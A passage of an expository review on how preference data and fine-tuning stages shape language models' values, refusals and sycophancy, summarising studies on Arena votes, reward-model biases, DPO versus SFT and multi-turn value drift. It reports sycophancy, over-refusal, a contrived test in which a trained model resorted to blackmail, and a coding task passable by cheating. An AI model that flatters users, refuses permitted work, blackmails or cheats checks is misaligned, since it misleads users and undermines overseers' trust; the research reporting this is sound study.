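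2. **Put each feature into words.** GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what sets the replies apart. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs. If its answers don't match the feature's values well enough, the researchers drop the feature.
3. **Test whether the feature predicts the choice.** A regression estimates how much each feature matters once length is accounted for:

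P(A chosen) = σ(a + b × feature + c × difference in word count)

Here σ is the same curve as in Bradley and Terry's formula. The constant *b* is positive if raters favour the feature and negative if they don't.

For the two replies about the dripping tap, the active features might be "asks a question instead of answering" for one and "uses a list" for the other. The first two steps need no ratings, so a developer can check how candidate replies vary before paying anyone to judge them.

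Movva and colleagues use this to compare PRISM with Community Alignment, whose raters had the same instruction to talk about values. PRISM's replies mostly differ in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic, while Community Alignment's differ in what they recommend, such as a luxury trip or a cheap one. This supports the claim that prompting one model for diverse values produces more varied content than sampling from 21 models.

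On average, the features recover about two-thirds of the predictive power of a reward model trained on the same data. The share is 93% for Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so the features leave most of what drives choices in HH-RLHF unexplained. In Community Alignment, where some raters explained their choices, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

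The method analyses only the replies, not the prompt. Embeddings carry little information about whether an answer is correct, so the researchers left out questions with a right answer, such as maths and code. The regression finds correlations, so a feature may predict raters' choices without being the reason for them, though a reward model can learn it either way.

### Seven datasets, seven sets of tastes

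Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The table lists some of the larger or more revealing effects, in percentage points. An effect of +20 means that, between two replies of equal length, the one with more of the feature wins roughly 60% of the time.

| Dataset | Helped a reply win | Made it lose |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives no harmful instructions (+14); advises directly instead of asking a question (+7) | Uncertain or evasive (−14); goes along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
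| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences (+44); neutral tone (+9) | Answers only "yes" (−32); won't give an opinion on controversial topics (−14) |
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refuses the request (−31); cautious and noncommittal (−21) |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36); traditional, cautious choices (+17) | Prose instead of lists (−48); stresses sustainability (−34) |
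| Reddit comments | Concise, direct advice (+31); informal language or slang (+7) | Brief reply with no substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Long, reflective answer (+10) | Fulfils a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | Short, minimal reply (−34) |

Raters in nearly all the datasets prefer a direct, relevant answer, usually with some structure. Beyond that, the datasets often conflict. Flippant jokes help a reply on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena users favour an informal tone, but PRISM's raters dislike it. Reddit users favour critical replies that dwell on what could go wrong, while Community Alignment's raters prefer optimistic ones.

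Developers routinely mix such datasets. When two datasets reward opposite things, the effects may cancel out, or the larger one may determine what the model learns without anyone deciding that it should. The usual training methods cannot represent a disagreement between datasets.

HH-RLHF's raters preferred direct advice to a question and disliked uncertainty, as one would expect if people judge each reply, including a clarifying question, before seeing where it leads. A model could easily overgeneralize from these choices and learn to always sound sure of itself. But a few narrower features, such as asking the user "why", had small positive effects on raters' preferences.

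Community Alignment's raters seem to have rejected replies that emphasised sustainability because those replies didn't answer the question. When someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, one reply insisted on renting or buying second-hand. When a beginner asked for help building a website, one reply opened with the environmental impact of web hosting. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters described themselves as being in the political centre or on the left.

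This is a side effect of the method that gave the dataset its variety. A model prompted to write four replies with diverse values will sometimes force a value into a conversation where it doesn't belong. Raters then mark the reply down, and a reward model may learn to penalize the value itself. Movva and colleagues warn that it could then penalize sustainability even in answers to questions where it matters. Wider coverage of values is therefore useful only if the replies expressing them are also good answers.

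Although Community Alignment was designed around values, its raters differed far more over formatting than over any other feature. Most liked lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The next most divisive features were sustainability and spiritual reflections, and opinions on both varied with raters' politics. Learning each person's taste in formatting from up to 16 conversations improved predictions of their other choices by only about one percentage point.

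### Arena's votes against refusals

The strongest effect on Arena was voters' dislike of refusals. The effect was −31 points, meaning that a reply that refused beat one that complied only about a third of the time. Where the refusal feature was most active, the refused requests were mostly for crude, sexual or violent stories, and voters almost always picked the reply that wrote one. Avoiding sexual content also had an effect of −14 points, even after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

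The contrast with HH-RLHF is weaker evidence about people's morals than it might seem, because Anthropic built the preference for safe replies into its red-teaming task, while Arena doesn't tell its visitors what to prefer. They vote on replies to their own requests, and someone who has just asked for an obscene story will be disappointed by a refusal.

A reward model trained on these votes learns the visitors' preferences. Movva and colleagues trained one from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. It got only 8.9% of the safety questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, because it had learned to prefer the unsafe answer.

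The researchers then found the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected labels, and trained the model again. Its accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points. Changes in its scores on the other parts of the test, including maths and instruction-following, were within the margin of error.

That is a large effect for such an easy change, and it is the paper's best evidence that the features describe something models learn. But the repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The paper gives no separate figure for harmless requests, which the models trained on HH-RLHF handled badly. Training a reward model to prefer refusals could bring back the same problem if some of the 1,000 refusals were unnecessary.

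Relabelling also replaces the voters' judgment with the developer's. Few people would object to this when the request is for something dangerous, but it is more debatable when the request is for a tasteless story, because the voter wanted the story and may have harmed nobody by asking.

The same votes decide Arena's rankings, so Movva and colleagues recalculated those too, with a chess-style rating system. With the 1,000 labels swapped, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The ratings of 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points, which suggests that a model's rank partly reflects how often it refuses requests.

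### Length, lists and jargon

Some preferences concern only the surface of a reply. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They began with 2,500 pairs of replies from the Skywork collection. When only one reply in a pair had a list or similar structure, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The paper attributes these choices to human annotators, but AI produced much of the Skywork collection, so the choices may partly reflect the preferences of AI judges.

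To test each feature separately, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite replies to change only that feature, as far as possible. Three people and four reward models trained on Skywork judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases across all five features, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. They disagreed least on structure, at about 15%, because people liked it too.

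A slight imbalance in the data can become a strong habit partly because of how reward models work. Under Bradley and Terry's formula, a 54.4% win rate corresponds to a difference of only 0.18 in score. But any difference decides which reply wins, so a reward model that had learned the 54.4% figure perfectly would still score the reply with jargon higher in every pair that was otherwise equal. Comparing reward models' percentages with human ones therefore makes the models look somewhat more biased than they are. The bias can still do harm, because reinforcement learning also trains the assistant toward replies that score only slightly higher.

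Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version was the rejected reply. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. The fix works only for biases that somebody has already noticed, so it is worth combining with a method that finds them automatically.

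### Flattery

Whether preference training makes a model more sycophantic depends on which replies the data favours. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) puts this in mathematical terms, using Bradley and Terry's formula. According to a summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreement and reward in the replies of the starting model. If each reply either agrees with the user or doesn't, that covariance is:

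p × (1 − p) × (average reward when agreeing − average reward when not agreeing)

Here *p* is the share of replies that agree before training. If *p* is 0.5, agreeing earns 0.4 more reward on average, and the penalty constant β is 1, training raises the share of agreeing replies by about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 percentage points. If agreeing earned 0.4 *less*, the share would fall by about as much. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, likewise notes that the direction depends on bias in the comparison data, so the result doesn't mean that RLHF always makes models more sycophantic.

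The datasets differ in how much they reward sycophancy. Reddit users favour a critical stance, which Movva and colleagues treat as the opposite of sycophancy, while Community Alignment's raters mark it down. A developer can therefore reduce sycophancy by choosing or reweighting data. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring agreement and correctness separately, and asking the same question on behalf of users with opposite views, because a polite reply can easily be mistaken for a sycophantic one.

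AI judges may reward flattery more than human raters do. In the controlled test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models were similar. But three commercial models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Developers who replaced human raters with AI judges of that generation may have made their assistants more sycophantic than the raters would have.

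## Do preference data set a model's values, or does earlier fine-tuning?

Most models go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before training on preference pairs, and the replies they learn to imitate during SFT can also teach values. Some researchers conclude that SFT sets a model's values and that preference optimization usually changes them little. Others have changed a model's values substantially with preference data, using pairs whose chosen and rejected replies express sharply different values. Both results are fairly well supported, and much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the pairs used.

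### Tracking a model's stance during training

The main evidence that SFT sets a model's values comes from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which measures values as stances on political and social questions. It uses 550 questions from the prompts people wrote for PRISM, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", covering 11 topics. At regular points in training, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging these probabilities over a topic gives, for example, 0.2 for support, 0.7 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose. If support later rises to 0.3, the shift is 0.1.

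The measure seems reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels and agreed with 92% of them. On a much larger sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o about 93% of the time. But "neutral" covers both a balanced answer and a refusal to answer, which matters for several of the results below.

### What SFT did

Bhatia and colleagues started from four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each on WildChat's real conversations and another on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model wrote.

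The two datasets shifted the same model's stance on immigration in different directions. WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral score by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca left the neutral score almost unchanged (0.01) and raised support by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions about immigration, but the shifts match the data: 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

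When the researchers looked more closely at 500 of WildChat's neutral examples, they found that 62% were refusals of some kind and only 38% gave a balanced answer. They attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies. OpenAI had trained that model on human preferences, so some of the effect the researchers credit to SFT may come from OpenAI's preference training.

### How small is "minimal"?

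Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using DPO, PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT) and SimPO. SimPO is similar to DPO but needs no frozen copy of the model, and it largely stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected replies once the chosen reply is ahead by a set margin. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect on values as minimal to none. The table gives their figures for UltraFeedback, with the shift in support first and the shift in neutral second.

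| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 / −0.05 | +0.07 / −0.13 | +0.11 / −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 / −0.10 | +0.02 / −0.12 | +0.18 / −0.17 |
| Climate action | +0.20 / −0.18 | +0.01 / −0.10 | +0.27 / −0.24 |

Some of these shifts are too large to call "minimal". A shift of 0.27 means the model supported climate action in about a quarter more of its answers. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18, more than the 0.15 that counted as a notable effect of SFT on Alpaca. All nine neutral scores also fell, so the changes are unlikely to be noise. If the table is for the Llama model trained on WildChat, as it appears to be, then training on UltraFeedback undid between a quarter and nearly half of the neutrality on immigration that the model had gained from WildChat.

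The paper plots the HH-RLHF results for abortion, where the stances barely changed. Ordinary preference data seems to have changed these models' stances less than SFT on WildChat did, and how much less depended on the topic and the method.

### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues explain the small shifts by a low value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected replies mostly take the same stance. They measured the gap as the distance between the two sides' stance scores:

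gap = √[(difference in support)² + (difference in neutral)² + (difference in oppose)²]

If the chosen side scores 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the rejected side scores 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the gap is √(0.01 + 0.01), or 0.14. The largest possible gap is 1.41, which occurs when the two sides take firmly opposite stances. For most relevant pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the gap was very small, and the replies differed mainly in length, tone and style.

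This is better evidence than Obi and colleagues' comparison of value categories, because their classifier often didn't reach the last reply. It may still understate the gap in HH-RLHF, because GPT-4o judged whole conversations, and the chosen and rejected versions share most of their text.

A low value gap would explain the small shifts under DPO, which learns only from the contrast between the two replies.

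### Gemini before and after its later training

The models in *Value Drifts* were small, and academics had trained them. In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar finding for two leading commercial models. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them SFT on Gemini's usual data and nothing else, and compared them with the versions that Google had released. The tests covered:

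- dilemmas, each in a single prompt, in which a model could make a misaligned choice;
- harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful;
- a coding task that the model could pass by cheating;
- 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio.

The SFT-only models and the released models scored similarly throughout. The researchers had expected the scores to differ, and now see SFT as a good stage for safety interventions.

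They also published the result as an informal update and warn against applying it to other companies' models, or even to future versions of Gemini. AI graders did the scoring, and many of the problems they flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms. The comparison covers all the training after SFT at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference data. It also measures safe behaviour, which is different from a model's opinions on topics such as abortion.

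A follow-up from Google DeepMind complicates the idea that these traits begin in SFT. The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied only the source of the replies. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the trained model expressed doubt that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. When the model was trained on Olmo's original replies, which came from other developers' models, both traits largely disappeared. The traits therefore came mostly from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have acquired them at any stage of its own training, including reinforcement learning.

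About 7% of the prompts had replies that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's replies to those prompts with Olmo's got rid of the confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

### Pairs built to disagree

If a narrow value gap between paired replies explains the small shifts, pairs with a wide gap should produce large ones. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one strongly supporting a position and one strongly opposing it. They marked every supporting reply as chosen in one version of the data and every opposing reply as chosen in the other.

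The table shows results for the Llama model that had learned neutrality from WildChat. The first figure in each cell is the rise in support after training on supportive choices, and the second is the rise in opposition after training on opposing ones.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.00 / +0.08 | +0.53 / +0.46 | +0.15 / +0.02 |
| Abortion | −0.01 / +0.01 | +0.84 / +0.90 | +0.43 / 0.00 |
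| Climate action | +0.05 / +0.04 | +0.44 / +0.57 | +0.24 / +0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 / +0.14 | +0.30 / +0.81 | −0.01 / −0.01 |

With DPO, preference data can set a model's stance. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards but moves the model only partway towards a stance it doesn't lean towards. Their immigration results fit that description, but their abortion results don't. There, a shift of 0.90 means a model that had nearly always stayed neutral ended up opposing abortion in at least 90% of its answers.

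The differences between methods are harder to interpret. The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for drifting from the SFT model, and weakening that penalty produced larger shifts. They attribute SimPO's modest effect to its margin. But they ran DPO with a learning rate (the size of each training step) 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which could explain much of the difference.

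PPO sometimes had a larger effect. For a model that had started from Alpaca, PPO training on opposing choices raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. That figure may be wrong, because the paper lists identical shifts for a Llama model and a Qwen model in this setting, and at least one set must be a mistake.

### Eleven mixtures of opinion

In the synthetic pairs, every label favoured the same side, but real raters disagree. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested what happens when the data contains labels favouring each side in known proportions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026).

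They used multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers differed. They set half of these aside for testing and rewrote each of the others in 25 ways for training.

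They then built 11 versions of the training data, in which the first group's answer was the "right" one for 0%, 10%, 20% and so on to 100% of examples. In each DPO pair, one group's answer is chosen and the other's is rejected, so every pair has a value gap. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Every stage before the last used an even mix of the two groups' answers.

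Two scores describe the result:

agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

amplification = agreement − *p* if *p* is above 0.5, or *p* − agreement if *p* is below 0.5

Here *p* is the share of the training data that favours group 1. Suppose 70% of the data favours the Democratic answer, and on 100 test questions the model gives the Democratic answer 85 times, the Republican answer 13 times and some other answer twice. Agreement is 85/98, or 0.87, and amplification is 0.87 − 0.70, or 17 percentage points, which means the model favours the majority answer more strongly than its data does.

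The next table gives amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and all the uneven mixtures except 0% and 100%. The highest possible average is 25, because a model can't agree with a group more than 100% of the time.

| Training path | Questions reworded in training | Questions absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
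| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

The models from every training path favoured the majority more strongly than the data did on questions that training had covered. On new questions, they still favoured the majority, but less strongly than the data did.

Part of the amplification comes from counting only the model's top answer. If 18 of a question's 25 versions favour one answer, a model that has learned this split perfectly will still pick that answer every time. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, amplification shrank, most of all for SFT, but didn't disappear. When the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering, amplification largely disappeared and agreement roughly followed the mixture. The results for direct answers may therefore be weak evidence about current reasoning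 models.

### Why balanced pairs leave a leaning in place

Liu and colleagues also tested whether more training could remove a political leaning. They used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from one that always sided with Republicans to one that almost always sided with Democrats, and then trained each further on every mixture.

A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought all 11 versions of Llama back to the middle. Balanced DPO data left them close to where they started, and undoing a strong leaning required a clear majority of opposing choices. Combining DPO and GRPO made a leaning even harder to undo. When GRPO followed DPO, four of the 11 versions of Llama and eight of the 11 versions of another model, OLMo 2, did not reach the middle with any data mixture.

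The contrast between SFT and DPO follows from their formulas. Take a question with two possible answers, where a share *q* of the examples favours the first. If training ran until the loss stopped falling, the odds of the model giving the first answer would be:

- after SFT: *q* / (1 − *q*)
- after DPO: starting odds × [*q* / (1 − *q*)]^(1/β)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to match the proportions in its data, so balanced data makes the model equally likely to take either side, wherever it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) multiplies the model's existing odds by a factor that depends on the data, and with balanced data that factor is one. A model that sides with Democrats nine times out of ten will therefore still do so after DPO on balanced data.

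The same formula may explain why DPO exaggerates a majority. With β at 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues used, a 70:30 split would multiply the odds by (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 5,000, though real training stops far short of that. Liu and colleagues also trained DPO at one-fortieth of SFT's learning rate, which probably helps explain why strong leanings were so hard to shift with DPO.

Early training still had an effect after later stages changed a model's answers. Some models were neutral after the first stage and Democratic by the end, while others were Democratic throughout. When a prompt told them to ignore the question and give the Republican answer, the initially neutral models switched 39% of the time and the others 14%. This gives some support to those who emphasise SFT, since two models with the same final leaning can differ in how easily a prompt overrides it.

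### Passing a leaning on to another model

Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. To test whether distillation passes on opinions, Liu and colleagues picked pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings and had each model answer 5,000 questions from ordinary tests of knowledge, common sense or maths. They then fine-tuned three smaller models on the answers.

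Although none of these tests involves giving opinions, the small models leaned the same way as their teachers for every training path, every pair of groups and every source of questions, including the maths problems. A model fine-tuned on another model's maths solutions may therefore pick up some of that model's political leanings. The effect was smallest when the teacher had been trained with SFT and then DPO.

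### Adding curated data one stage at a time

The experiments so far either used general-purpose data or created the disagreement artificially. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, September 2026) used data that experts had written to teach a specific set of values, and added it at each stage separately. Seven scholars of Islamic ethics, law and theology spent about a year looking for questions that existing models answered badly and writing better answers. Their work produced 2,782 examples for SFT and 5,386 preference pairs.

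The team mixed these into a much larger training set for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained three versions: a baseline without the new data, one with the new SFT examples, and one with the examples and the pairs. Three senior scholars compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model wrote each answer.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie or both failed |
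|---|---|---|---|
| New SFT data vs. baseline | 51.3% | 14.4% | 34.2% |
| Both kinds vs. baseline | 45.8% | 12.7% | 41.6% |
| Both kinds vs. new SFT data only | 28.0% | 20.9% | 51.1% |

The SFT examples made a large difference, although they were only about 0.1% of the SFT data. The preference pairs were nearly 3% of the preference data, but the improvement they brought could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.17).

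This result supports SFT less strongly than it appears to, because the model had little left to learn from the preference pairs. Their prompts all came from the SFT set, and an expert had written the chosen answer in 91% of pairs, so the model had already trained on much the same material. Sencar and colleagues didn't train a version on the pairs alone, which would have shown whether preference data could set a model's values by itself.

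The judgments are also weak evidence, because the scholars who made them had helped define the values in question and agreed with each other only slightly better than chance when comparing the two versions with new data (a kappa of 0.04). Both of those versions wrote answers more than twice as long as the baseline's, and longer answers tended to win. Length can't explain the small gap between the two, since their answers averaged 340 and 335 words.

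### A gap that nobody can see

The value gap between preferred and rejected responses accounts for most of these results. UltraFeedback's pairs rarely differ in stance, and training on them changed stances modestly. DPO on the synthetic pairs, which differ only in stance, changed stances a lot. In the study of Islamic ethics, the pairs differed in values, but SFT had already taught the model the preferred side.

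Sycophancy fits this pattern less well. DPO made Olmo 3 much more likely to give up correct answers under pressure, and Blank and colleagues searched the model's preference data for the cause. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 of roughly 260,000 examples, and in those both replies complied with a reasonable request. Someone reading the pairs would have concluded that they were unrelated to sycophancy.

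The difference lay in the models that wrote the replies. Qwen3 32B, which wrote many of the chosen replies, was 22.5 times as likely to give in as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the corresponding rejected ones. Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of Olmo on replies from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in how sycophantic the trained model became. Fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that contrast chosen with rejected replies increased it at least as much as DPO.

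Other tests also point to the preference stage. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how much a model's answers shift towards the user's stated opinion. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, this shift rose from 19 to 42 at the DPO stage. But Tülu 3, an earlier model from the same institute, became slightly *less* sycophantic after its DPO stage, which used replies from a mixed pool of models.

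A low value gap in the text therefore predicts small changes only in the stances that someone measured. Preference training could still change the model's behaviour in other ways, and to anticipate those changes, a developer would also have to test the models that wrote the replies.

### Refusing is not the same as taking a side

Bhatia and colleagues found that training on HH-RLHF hardly changed a model's stance on abortion, yet the models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on its red-teaming data learned to refuse a large share of requests. Both findings can be true because the two replies in a pair may differ widely in willingness to help but not in views on abortion or immigration, as when one reply helps with a burglary and the other apologises.

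The audit can't show which training stage caused the refusals, because it reported results only for models trained with both SFT and DPO. Many chosen replies already refuse or fail to answer, so SFT alone might have been enough to cause the refusals.

The stance measure also blurs this distinction, because it scores a refusal as neutral. Models that became less neutral after training on UltraFeedback may have changed their opinions, or they may just have become more willing to state them. A balanced answer and a refusal differ considerably for a user who asks about abortion, and future versions of the measure could easily count them separately.

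### Values over a longer conversation

Nearly all of this evidence comes from replies to a single message. Bhatia and colleagues asked isolated questions, Google put each dilemma in a single prompt, and Liu and colleagues used multiple choice. Several multi-turn tests of values suggest that a model's first reply can be a poor predictor of its later ones.

In *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026), an assistant model talked to a simulated user for ten turns about situations that set two reasonable values against each other. Some situations set self-direction (choosing for oneself) against security, and others set universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. After each reply, a simple classifier used the assistant's internal activations to score the assistant on both values, in standard deviations.

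The models' values shifted during conversations even when nobody steered them. Between the first and last turns, Qwen3 14B shifted by 0.97 towards universalism and away from power, and by 0.87 towards security and away from self-direction. Llama 3.1 70B did not shift on the first trade-off and moved 0.50 towards self-direction on the second. When the simulated user argued for a value, the assistant tended to shift towards it. Instructing the assistant to favour a value often seemed to work at first, but the effect faded or reversed within a few turns.

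Other tests find similar drift. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) prompted two models to express either strong benevolence or the opposite, and both effects faded towards neutral over 100 turns. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a new source of pressure in each round and tracks how the ethical risk in the replies changes. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes a test built from WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable and a later one broke one of the benchmark's requirements.

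These tests were run on finished models, so they can't show which training stage causes the drift. Blank and colleagues did compare stages over two turns, but they measured whether a model abandons a correct answer, which reflects accuracy more than values. No published experiment seems to have tracked a model's values through a long conversation both after SFT and after preference training. The existing comparisons between stages would therefore miss a model that stays neutral on immigration in its first reply but sides with the user by its fifth.
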